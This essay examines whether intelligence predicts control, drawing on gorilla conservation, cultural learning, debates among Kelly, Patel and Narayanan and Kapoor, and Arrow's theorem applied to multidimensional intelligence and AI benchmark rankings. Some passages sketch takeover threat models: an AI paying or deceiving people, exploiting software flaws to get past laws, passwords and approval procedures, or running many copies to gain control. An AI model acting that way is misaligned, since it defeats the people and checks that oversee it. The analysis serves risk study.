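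In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo calls the version about machines the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Humans control the world through certain tasks, such as coordinating large societies and developing technology. If machines become better than humans at those tasks and are not inclined to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, shortens the argument to two claims: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic". His version also starts with AGIs being more powerful, so it doesn't explain how intelligence leads to power.

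With that step put back, the argument has four parts:

1. Humans decide the fate of gorillas and most other large animals, although many of these animals are stronger or faster.
2. Humans can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. Intelligence can produce strength, speed and protection, but strength, speed and protection cannot produce intelligence.
4. So intelligence is the criterion that predicts control, for machines as well as for animals.

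The claim about gorillas is easy to support, because people caused both the decline and the recovery of the mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Hunting and farming had reduced them to about 250 by the early 1980s. Park guards, vets and income from tourists then helped the population recover to 604 in the 2015–16 count.

The argument needs some qualification, because humans have a great deal of power over what happens to other large animals but do not always use it on purpose or well. Nobody decided that there should be 250 gorillas, and the decline was mostly a side effect of people wanting land and meat. The philosopher Michael Marder, writing in The Philosophical Salon, points out that a species that moulds almost any environment to its needs is also threatening its own life-support systems, which he counts as a failure to adapt. Humans also have much less control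 over small animals, such as rats, which are hard to remove from cities.

### Whether culture did the work

Human brains have been about their present size for well over 100,000 years. Yet when the last ice age ended, some 12,000 years ago, there were probably only a few million people, all living by hunting and gathering. They had already helped wipe out many large animals, but they had no farms, cities or ships that could cross an ocean. Since then, human control has grown enormously as people have accumulated knowledge and tools and become able to work together in larger numbers. Larger brains cannot explain this growth.

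The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds on this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), where he collects cases of capable people who found themselves without the right local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had been raising children for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Inuit how to make fur clothing and drive dog sleds, and he completed the route. (Even with Inuit skills, more than a hundred men in one place would have struggled to find enough food.)

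Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran short of food on the way back. The Yandruwandha, the local Aboriginal people, gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared the plant in a way that reduced the danger. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, apparently without all the necessary steps, and grew weaker while eating plenty of it. Both died, probably in part from vitamin deficiency. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

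Whole groups can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, or bows and arrows, and did without them for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught the group to make them again. Henrich explains the disappearance of bone tools and fishing from Tasmania in a similar way, arguing that after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, its small population had fewer experts to copy. Some archaeologists dispute this, partly because giving up fish may have been a sensible change of diet.

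No one became less intelligent in any of these cases. They are good evidence that a clever person can't work out in one season what a community learned over many generations, but they aren't evidence that just any animal could have inherited it.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested what sets humans apart before schooling has any effect. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children should have led by a similar margin on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from one another.

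Physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, and working out from a rattle which cup held something. Social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, and judging what somebody was trying to do. The average scores were:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
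| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

(Guessing would earn 33% or 50% on many of the tasks, so the table is better for comparing species on one row than for comparing rows.)

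Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills give children access to everything else. Children and chimpanzees had equal averages on the physical tasks, but they differed widely on some of them. Chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. The researchers therefore allow that humans may instead have a special ability to reason about causes they cannot see, including other people's thoughts. This ability would be more general than a talent for culture.

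The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning scale, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees narrows from 38 points to 20. Age also complicates the result. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and ten-year-old children would undoubtedly have beaten them on the physical tasks as well. Herrmann and colleagues would credit culture for most of that later lead, but the brain also keeps developing after age two, and this experiment could not separate the two causes.

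Social skill alone does not give a species control either. The researchers mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but dogs are not in control. Ants cooperate in colonies of millions without building up knowledge from one generation to the next.

Defenders of the control argument reply that culture itself rests on what individuals can do. Some psychologists have come close to testing this by raising chimpanzees at home. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought up a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua was ahead in some ways at first, but she never learned to speak. Another chimpanzee, Viki, managed about four words after years of patient training. These animals had human culture all around them and could absorb only a little of it. (Speech was an unfair test, since a chimpanzee's vocal control is poor.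 Later apes did better with signs and symbols, though none came close to an ordinary child.)

This reply seems right, and Bostrom's account is compatible with it. He describes a modest advantage in general intelligence that led to language, technology and complex organisation and then compounded over time. Learning from other people also counts as intelligence under the working definition, since it means using information to reach goals. Human control seems to have depended on both brains and culture, so neither can take all the credit. Humans have more of both than gorillas do, but they have roughly the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago and far more culture.

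So the second premise holds only in a weaker form. Human abilities made control possible, but humans gained it through accumulated culture. Without such culture, intelligence seems to give an animal little control. Chimpanzees can solve problems that leopards cannot, yet leopards prey on them. Only humans have combined such abilities with a culture that keeps growing, and we cannot determine from a single case how much each contributed. Mayr and Sagan could not settle their debate for the same reason, since they had only one planet as evidence.

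The cultural explanation is less reassuring about machines than it may seem. A language model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, and its owner can copy everything it has learned in minutes, whereas teaching a child takes twenty years. Ngo has remarked that standard arguments about AI risk ignore how much humans owe to cultural evolution. He lists copying, learning from one another and self-improvement as three ways AI systems could surpass humans, and culture did the first two for humans.

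### Hands, energy and experiments

The third premise is that intelligence can produce the other advantages but they cannot produce it. The first half is true of humans, but only because they had hands. Dolphins have large brains and live in groups, but with flippers and in water they could not light a fire or smelt metal however clever they were. Yudkowsky uses the same history to mock the idea that an AI needs a robot body before it can do anything interesting over the internet. He has a point, since a program that can send messages and pay people can get them to do physical work for it. But it then depends on people who agree to help, or who at least don't realize what they are helping.

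The second half of the premise is false if it covers physical resources in general. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so our ancestors could not have sustained it without good food. Large AI models likewise need many chips and a lot of electricity. Resources produce intelligence, which is then used to get more resources. The premise is right that muscle alone does not start this cycle, since doubling an animal's strength brings it no closer to inventing the lever.

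Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raises a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. Besides denying that intelligence is a single dimension, he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything in the library and thinking hard. Somebody has to run experiments, many of which give contradictory results and lead to further experiments, and the processes in living cells take time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

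Kelly thinks simulation does not remove the problem. A simulated cell runs faster than a real one only because the model leaves something out, and checking whether the missing part mattered takes an experiment at normal speed. He accepts that AI will speed up science a good deal but denies that it will bring instant results.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Yudkowsky's essay lists things that sound absurd when someone promises them all at once, including a visit to Mars, cures for cancer and ageing, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Of these four, only the proof can be done without a laboratory, patients or a rocket.

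Intelligence can still help researchers learn more from experiments. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape in minutes, when a laboratory might take months or years to determine it. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out.

Kelly's point is incomplete as an objection to the control argument, though. Progress in curing ageing is limited by how fast natural processes run, but gaining control only requires getting ahead of a rival. The people who drove mammoths from their pastures did not need cell biology. A machine that could not speed up a single clinical trial might still outmanoeuvre people if the contest depended on things like planning, money or persuasion.

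### Clever people and powerful people

If intelligence predicts control, the most intelligent people should be in charge, but on the whole they are not. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that, by this definition, the most intelligent man in the world must be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

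This report's definition of intelligence is close to Patel's, so the Stalin example needs an answer. Stalin reached his goals with an army, a secret police and a party that obeyed him. The definition concerns what someone can do by using information, so a fair comparison has to give the people being compared the same starting resources. A mediocre heir who inherits a kingdom gains power without becoming more intelligent. If we count the kingdom as part of the heir's intelligence, "intelligence gives control" becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

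Resources aside, Patel observes that physicists don't run the world, and he suspects that extreme power may correlate more with height than with skill at abstract reasoning. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

Research on less extreme cases finds a modest link. A 2007 meta-analysis by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between tested intelligence and later income. A study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests found that the typical head of a large company scored above about 83% of the population. About one man in six scored higher than that, and most of those men did not run large companies.

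Intelligence can be weakly linked to control among people but strongly linked to it between species, because people differ much less from one another than from gorillas. Suppose control is the sum of ability and everything else, such as luck, family and connections. Among people, let ability have a standard deviation of 1 and everything else a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between ability and control is then 1/√(1² + 5²), or about 0.2, as it is for income. If two beings differ in ability by 50, the difference between them in everything else still has a standard deviation of only 5√2, or about 7. The less able one would therefore need an advantage in everything else of about seven standard deviations to have more control.

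The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that ability keeps adding to control at the same rate far beyond the human range. It also assumes that "everything else" follows the same distribution for both beings. That is doubtful for a machine, which starts without legal rights or property and runs on hardware that someone else can switch off. Still, the calculation shows why we can infer little from the career prospects of physicists about gorillas or about a machine far more capable than any person.

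Patel thinks the link between intelligence and control is stronger for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a nation's average IQ predicts its fortunes better than a person's IQ predicts theirs. (National IQ data are poor, and richer countries have better schools and health, which raise scores, so the Trevithick example is better evidence.) Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

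A reader commenting on Patel's essay defends the control argument. The reader argues that achieving large aims takes both clever planning and social authority, which usually belong to different people. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals, which would remove much of the difficulty of getting others to cooperate. The reader concludes that such systems would gain control, provided people create them and give them the opportunity. Much of the disagreement is about how easily people could withhold that opportunity.

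### Asking about power directly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather drop intelligence from the discussion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. They argue that power, rather than intelligence, is at stake, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Technology has increased human power enormously without any change in human biology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

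*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) supports part of this. Like Barack and Jaegle, it treats intelligence as a property of an individual together with its tools, and it compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write. But a person helped by a machine may have nothing to add. In chess, teams of a human and a computer used to beat computers playing alone. Today's programs are so strong that the human partner contributes almost nothing, and overruling the program would usually lead to a worse move. The human in such a team is in charge only as long as the human decides whether to act on the machine's advice.

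Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can beat trained people at many real-world tasks by as wide a margin as it does at chess. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from sheer computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can already come close to the best possible result.

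Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about limits outside the AI system. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks come from deploying a system, not developing it, so laws, institutions and slow-moving organisations have many chances to shape what happens. Scott Alexander replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a system can't overcome external limits by improving its own design.

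Whether they are right depends on the limit. Better reasoning does not make cell cultures grow faster, so Kelly's limits hold at any level of intelligence. But laws, passwords, budgets and approval procedures depend on people and the software they write. A clever enough system might persuade, pay or deceive the people, or find a flaw in the software. These limits are outside the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the system's intelligence affects how long they last.

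In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, the Substack writer oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies. The objection is sound, and the history of other species supports it. People took thousands of years to gain control over most large animals, and the slow pace did not help them.

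The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related distinction in AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, where he describes intelligence as a capacity and a resource for solving problems rather than an entity like a person. The phrase "second species" makes this easy to forget, because a species has interests of its own. A model that designs proteins on request may be highly intelligent and still control nothing. Only one premise of Ngo's argument concerns intelligence. The argument also requires AI systems to act on their own in pursuit of large, long-term goals, and those goals to conflict with what people want.

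Agents with no intelligence can also do enormous harm. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1520 it swept through the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac, months before Hernán Cortés and his many local allies captured the city. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which changed the planet more than humans have so far. Software without intelligence can do harm too. In August 2012, a faulty program with permission to trade lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

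Cyanobacteria would count as extremely powerful by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, since they modified their environment on a vast scale. Control is used here in the narrower sense of deciding what happens. The smallpox virus could not choose its victims or notice that doctors were vaccinating everyone around each new case, and the doctors had eradicated it by 1980. Viruses do adapt by evolving, which is how influenza escapes old vaccines, but they do not aim at anything. The mindless cases therefore show that a ranking by intelligence would be a poor guide to danger, but not that something can take control without intelligence.

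### Intelligence as a predictor of control

Anyone who values intelligence because it gives control is using control as the criterion and intelligence as evidence of it. The distinction matters in practice when a system has much of one and little of the other. A model that proves new theorems on a computer with no network connection could be far more intelligent than a program with authority to launch missiles, but a defence minister should give more attention to the program because it controls weapons.

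Intelligence is still a better candidate than strength or speed for the main predictor of control, because it is general. It can help its owner find money, allies, tools and weapons, and get around obstacles that nobody foresaw. A cheetah's speed helps it catch gazelles but is useful for very little else. This advantage is what remains of Yudkowsky's asymmetry once we allow for hands, energy and accumulated knowledge.

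The argument is imprecise about when intelligence will lead to control. Somebody who had compared brains 100,000 years ago and predicted that humans would soon control the planet would have picked the right species but been wrong by some 90,000 years, because humans still lacked the necessary culture. For a machine that already has that culture, control is more likely to depend on whether it has goals of its own, whether it has access to money and equipment, and whether people are able and willing to stop it. An intelligence score measures none of these, so a government that wants to know whether an AI system could take control has to examine each one separately, as well as what the system can do.

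## Many abilities or one quantity

The control argument assumes that one being can have more intelligence than another, as one rod can be longer than another. Kevin Kelly denied this in 2017, in the Technium essay where he also attacked thinkism. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He asks readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that nobody has evidence for any such ranking. Zoologists can measure many kinds of animal thinking but have no single measure that covers them all. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, more than any person could, but is dim in other ways.

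A commentary on the essay in The New Atlantis compares a dog, a crow and a chimpanzee. Dogs respond to human tones of voice and body language in ways that chimpanzees cannot, and crows use tools in ways that dogs cannot. The writer concludes that it makes little sense to ask which is most intelligent.

These examples suggest that abilities do not vary together across species, but not that "smarter" is meaningless. A house has many features, such as size, condition and location, yet it sells for a single price because buyers collectively determine how much each feature counts. Kelly's conclusion follows only if nothing determines how much each ability counts towards intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nothing does.

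### Why no weighting is privileged

They first criticize "human-level" intelligence, the level AI researchers mention most often, for three reasons. First, the standard shifts. People once considered mastery of chess a peak of human intellect, but stopped counting it once computers had mastered it. Second, the standard is vague, because even simple programs beat people at something, and it is unclear how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. Third, it is arguably unprincipled, because it takes the abilities of one species as the measure of all. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling. Humans learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and soon forget facts and skills they don't use. A standard modelled on humans tends to give little weight to such weaknesses.

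The complaint about shifting the standard seems the weakest. People expected a chess champion to be clever in other ways because human champions usually are. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Its victory showed people that chess is poor evidence of general ability in a machine, which gave them a good reason to change the standard.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to build an exact scale. The builder has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results into one number, perhaps with a formula that keeps the total low if the system fails badly at something important. Somebody else could make different choices at each step, get a very different number, and have about as good a claim to be measuring general intelligence.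 There are a great many choices to make because the working definition of intelligence refers to goals and environments, and both are countless.

Vision, for example, takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to program computers to pick out the objects in a cluttered room. A scale that includes vision adds it to skills with which it has little in common, such as solving verbal puzzles, while a scale that excludes it ignores a large part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Both choices are defensible, and they can rank the same systems differently. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" (2007) uses a mathematical rule to set the weights, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

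Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we should stop trying to say which of two very different beings is smarter overall, and by how much. This is right if the comparison has no particular purpose, but given a purpose, some weightings of abilities are better than others. An agency that hires translators has good reason to weight languages heavily and ignore chess, and a company that wants to automate office work can defend using a human standard for that job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject the idea that one weighting is correct for every purpose.

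### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the usual progression from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence with a distinction between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, whether outwardly, by acting as we do, or inwardly, by working in the same way underneath. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only for outward familiarity. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses, which like us have to find food and mates, are more familiar than AI. A strange intelligence may still be very high, because the terms describe resemblance and not amount.

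Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be strange, with superhuman results and absurd mistakes even within a single field. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, though critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool humans without leading anyone to conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

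The comparison is fair as far as general intelligence goes. If an adult mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle, we would suspect serious trouble with many other tasks, because such failures tend to occur together in people. We have no such reason to suspect wider trouble in a system that works differently. By the same reasoning, one brilliant result is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities. But a blind spot can still be a good reason not to use a system. A driving program that misreads a slightly altered stop sign is dangerous, however intelligent it is otherwise.

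### Profiles, dominance and weights

An ability profile is a list of numbers (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), one for each of n abilities. Profile a dominates profile b if aᵢ is at least as high as bᵢ for every ability i, and higher for at least one. A weighting gives the abilities nonnegative weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1. The weighted average of profile a is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Suppose system A scores 9 on one ability and 2 on another, while system B scores 5 on both. Each leads on one ability, so neither dominates. If the first ability has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's weighted average is 9w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 7w, and B's is always 5. A has the higher average only if 2 + 7w is greater than 5, so w must be greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

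Giving the abilities equal weight doesn't settle how to combine the scores, because there is more than one way to take an average. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so it penalises uneven scores. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. If the first ability is mathematics, splitting it into algebra and geometry would make it count twice as much as the second.

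| How the scores are combined | A (9, 2) | B (5, 5) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean | 4.2 | 5 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, first ability split in two | 6.7 | 5 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, second ability split in two | 4.3 | 5 | B |

(The last two rows assume that each system does equally well on both halves of the divided ability.)

The choice of scale also matters. If a tester marks the second ability out of 20 instead of 10, A's profile becomes (9, 4) and B's becomes (5, 10), and B now leads on the arithmetic mean by 7.5 to 6.5. The ranking by geometric mean doesn't change, because doubling everyone's score on one ability multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor. But the geometric mean needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to every original score gives A (19, 12) and B (15, 15), and A then leads by about 15.1 to 15.

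None of these choices can reverse the order of two profiles when one dominates the other. The dominant profile's weighted average is at least as high under every weighting, and strictly higher if every ability has some weight. Conversely, if one profile's weighted average is at least as high as another's under every weighting, that profile must be at least as high on each ability, because one of the weightings puts all the weight on that ability.

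### Abilities as voters

Someone who distrusts the numbers could keep only the systems' ranking on each ability. Combining the rankings then works like an election, with the abilities as voters and the systems as candidates. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) applies this idea to any concept with several dimensions, such as how democratic a country is. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies it to AI benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule), where each task is a voter.

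Majority voting can go in circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from three older language models answering questions in formal logic:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

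GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on most of the measures.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Applied to abilities, his theorem covers any case with at least two abilities and at least three systems to rank. No rule that uses only the separate rankings can meet all of these conditions:

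- It produces a consistent overall order whatever the separate rankings are.
- A system that is ahead on every ability is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each ability, and not on any third system.
- No single ability always decides the result.

Many benchmarks break the condition about third systems. Zhang and Hardt imagine nine tasks and three models, two of which tie for first place on head-to-head wins. They then add a fourth model, which one of the leaders beats on all nine tasks and the other beats on only six. This breaks the tie, although the original three models still rank in the same order on every task. Gordienko and colleagues found a real case in a comparison that ranked 15 models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and shortness of answers. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than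 all the others, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, which had previously ranked lower. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's.

Zhang and Hardt also studied 18 existing benchmarks and found that benchmarks were less stable when their tasks ranked the models more differently. Eleven of the 18 rank models by head-to-head wins. In over half of those, adding certain weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list of top models. This is a worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the additions that would disrupt the rankings most. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that testing a wide range of very different abilities will produce a reliable overall ranking.

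The difficulties shrink when the separate rankings largely agree. Gordienko and colleagues found a circular result in 51 of 57 subjects when they searched for one, but majority voting gave a consistent order in about 94% of all the combinations of models and measures they tried, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. They also proved that Arrow's conditions no longer conflict when the measures disagree in certain orderly ways. One such case requires an odd number of measures and models that can all be placed on a line, perhaps from small to large. Each measure must rank one point on the line highest and rank models lower the further they are from it in either direction.

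Arrow's theorem does not apply to rules that use the scores themselves, such as averaging. But those rules need scores that can sensibly be combined, and different abilities may be measured on different types of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of football, where running speed has a ratio scale but a player's vision and ball control have no natural unit.

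Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions that fall into two or more groups, each with its own type of scale, when levels in different groups can't be compared. Her conditions are like Arrow's, but she adds that a tiny change in the scores must not overturn a clear lead. Any rule that meets these conditions has to ignore every group but one. A ranking of footballers would then have to rest on speed alone or vision alone, and many people would say that it no longer ranked overall ability.

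Hedden and Nebel reject one of the conditions, which requires the overall order to stay the same whenever the numbers on a scale change in a permitted way. This is reasonable if only the unit has changed. Suppose a memory test records how many digits each person can repeat, and the tester starts counting in pairs. Everyone's number halves but nobody's memory changes, so the overall order should stay the same. If everyone's memory really halved, the gaps between people's memories would shrink too, and somebody with a larger vocabulary might reasonably move ahead in the overall order. The numbers alone are the same in both cases, so the condition covers both. Once each entry keeps its unit ("eight digits" and not just "8"), there is much less reason to accept the condition, and a great many rules meet all the other conditions.

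This makes overall comparisons possible despite the theorem, but it doesn't help us choose between the rules. Hedden and Nebel allow that, for some concepts, nothing may determine which rule is correct. Chilson and Schwitzgebel place intelligence in this position because it has too many possible scales.

### Clear verdicts without a single scale

A comparison with several acceptable scales is vague, but it can still have clear answers in some cases. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss the word "healthier" in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse. She is clearly less healthy than Bill if her heart is also worse, and clearly healthier if it is far better. Somewhere in between, it is hard to say who is healthier and there is no sharp cut-off, but people still use the word without trouble.

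System A can be treated the same way. Suppose reasonable people disagree about the weight of the first ability, but all put it between 0.3 and 0.7. A's weighted average then lies between 4.1 and 6.9, so they may disagree about whether A beats B, which scores 5. But they will all agree that a system with the profile (7, 7) beats A and that one with (4, 4) loses to it, although there is no dominance in either case. So Kelly's "meaningless" is too strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept at least one verdict of this sort, since they agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

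If one profile is better than another on every ability, the ranking doesn't depend on how the abilities are weighted. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in reply to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so each is a better centre fielder than he is. Likewise, a machine that was better than people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people.

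A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence. This is fair, but dominance depends less on the list of abilities than a weighted average does. If a machine leads on every ability on a list, adding one on which people lead would end the machine's dominance but could not make people dominant. The list also only needs to include abilities that people care about, such as planning, persuasion and scientific reasoning. Choosing abilities this way is anthropocentric, but it makes sense if the question is whether machines could replace or outmanoeuvre people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which refers to "virtually all domains of interest", comes close to dominance over such a list.

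Kelly doubts that any machine could do this. He says that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones. He also says that although machines as a class beat humans at every physical feat, no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He may well be right about trade-offs, but a machine does not have to match the best specialised machine in each field to beat people in all of them. A general system could play worse chess than the best chess program and still beat every human player. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed, and a machine can have far more memory and energy than a brain.

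Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans will likely keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. A different architecture is a reason to expect a different profile of abilities, but it doesn't imply that any of the machine's abilities will stay below the human level. They may be right, but they are predicting how engineering will turn out, and the multidimensional view doesn't require that prediction.

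Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, on one dimension after another. Suppose humans score (5, 5) on two dimensions and a machine moves from (2, 4) to (9, 4) and then to (9, 6). The machine starts below humans on both dimensions and ends above them on both, without ever resembling them. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for AI to act just like us before they expect superintelligence might be caught off guard.

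### When one number loses little

If abilities rise and fall together, the choice of weights hardly matters. Three people with the profiles (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) rank in the same order under every weighting. Human abilities follow a looser version of this pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same with much more varied tests, and *General capability* mentions positive correlations between measures as different as reaction time and general knowledge. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold.

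The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises what the scores have in common. A closely related summary, and an easier one to calculate, is the first principal component. The statistician puts all the tests on the same footing, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.) If there are n tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, this component captures a share (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of all the variation. For three tests:

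| Correlation between each pair | Share the first component captures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 93% |

The first component's share can mislead. In the top row, even three unrelated tests give a first component with a third of the variation, because it is one dimension out of three. The general factor, g, leaves out the variation peculiar to each test, so its share is lower than the first component's. With correlations of 0.6, it accounts for 60% of the variation. In broad sets of tests taken by people, g typically accounts for 40 to 50%. That is enough for IQ, which estimates g, to predict academic achievement and job performance fairly well, but g leaves about half of the differences between people on the separate tests unexplained.

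Correlation also makes dominance more common. If abilities were independent and two people were picked at random, one would dominate the other on two tests half the time, but on ten tests only once in 512 times. Suppose instead that each score is the sum of a general level and a part specific to the test, and that the specific parts of two beings differ by a random amount on each test. If the gap in general level is as large as the standard deviation of those random differences, the one with the higher level leads on all ten tests about 18% of the time. If the gap is three times as large, this rises to about 99%. A professional centre fielder dominates Felten for much the same reason, because the gap between them is large compared with the variation from skill to skill.

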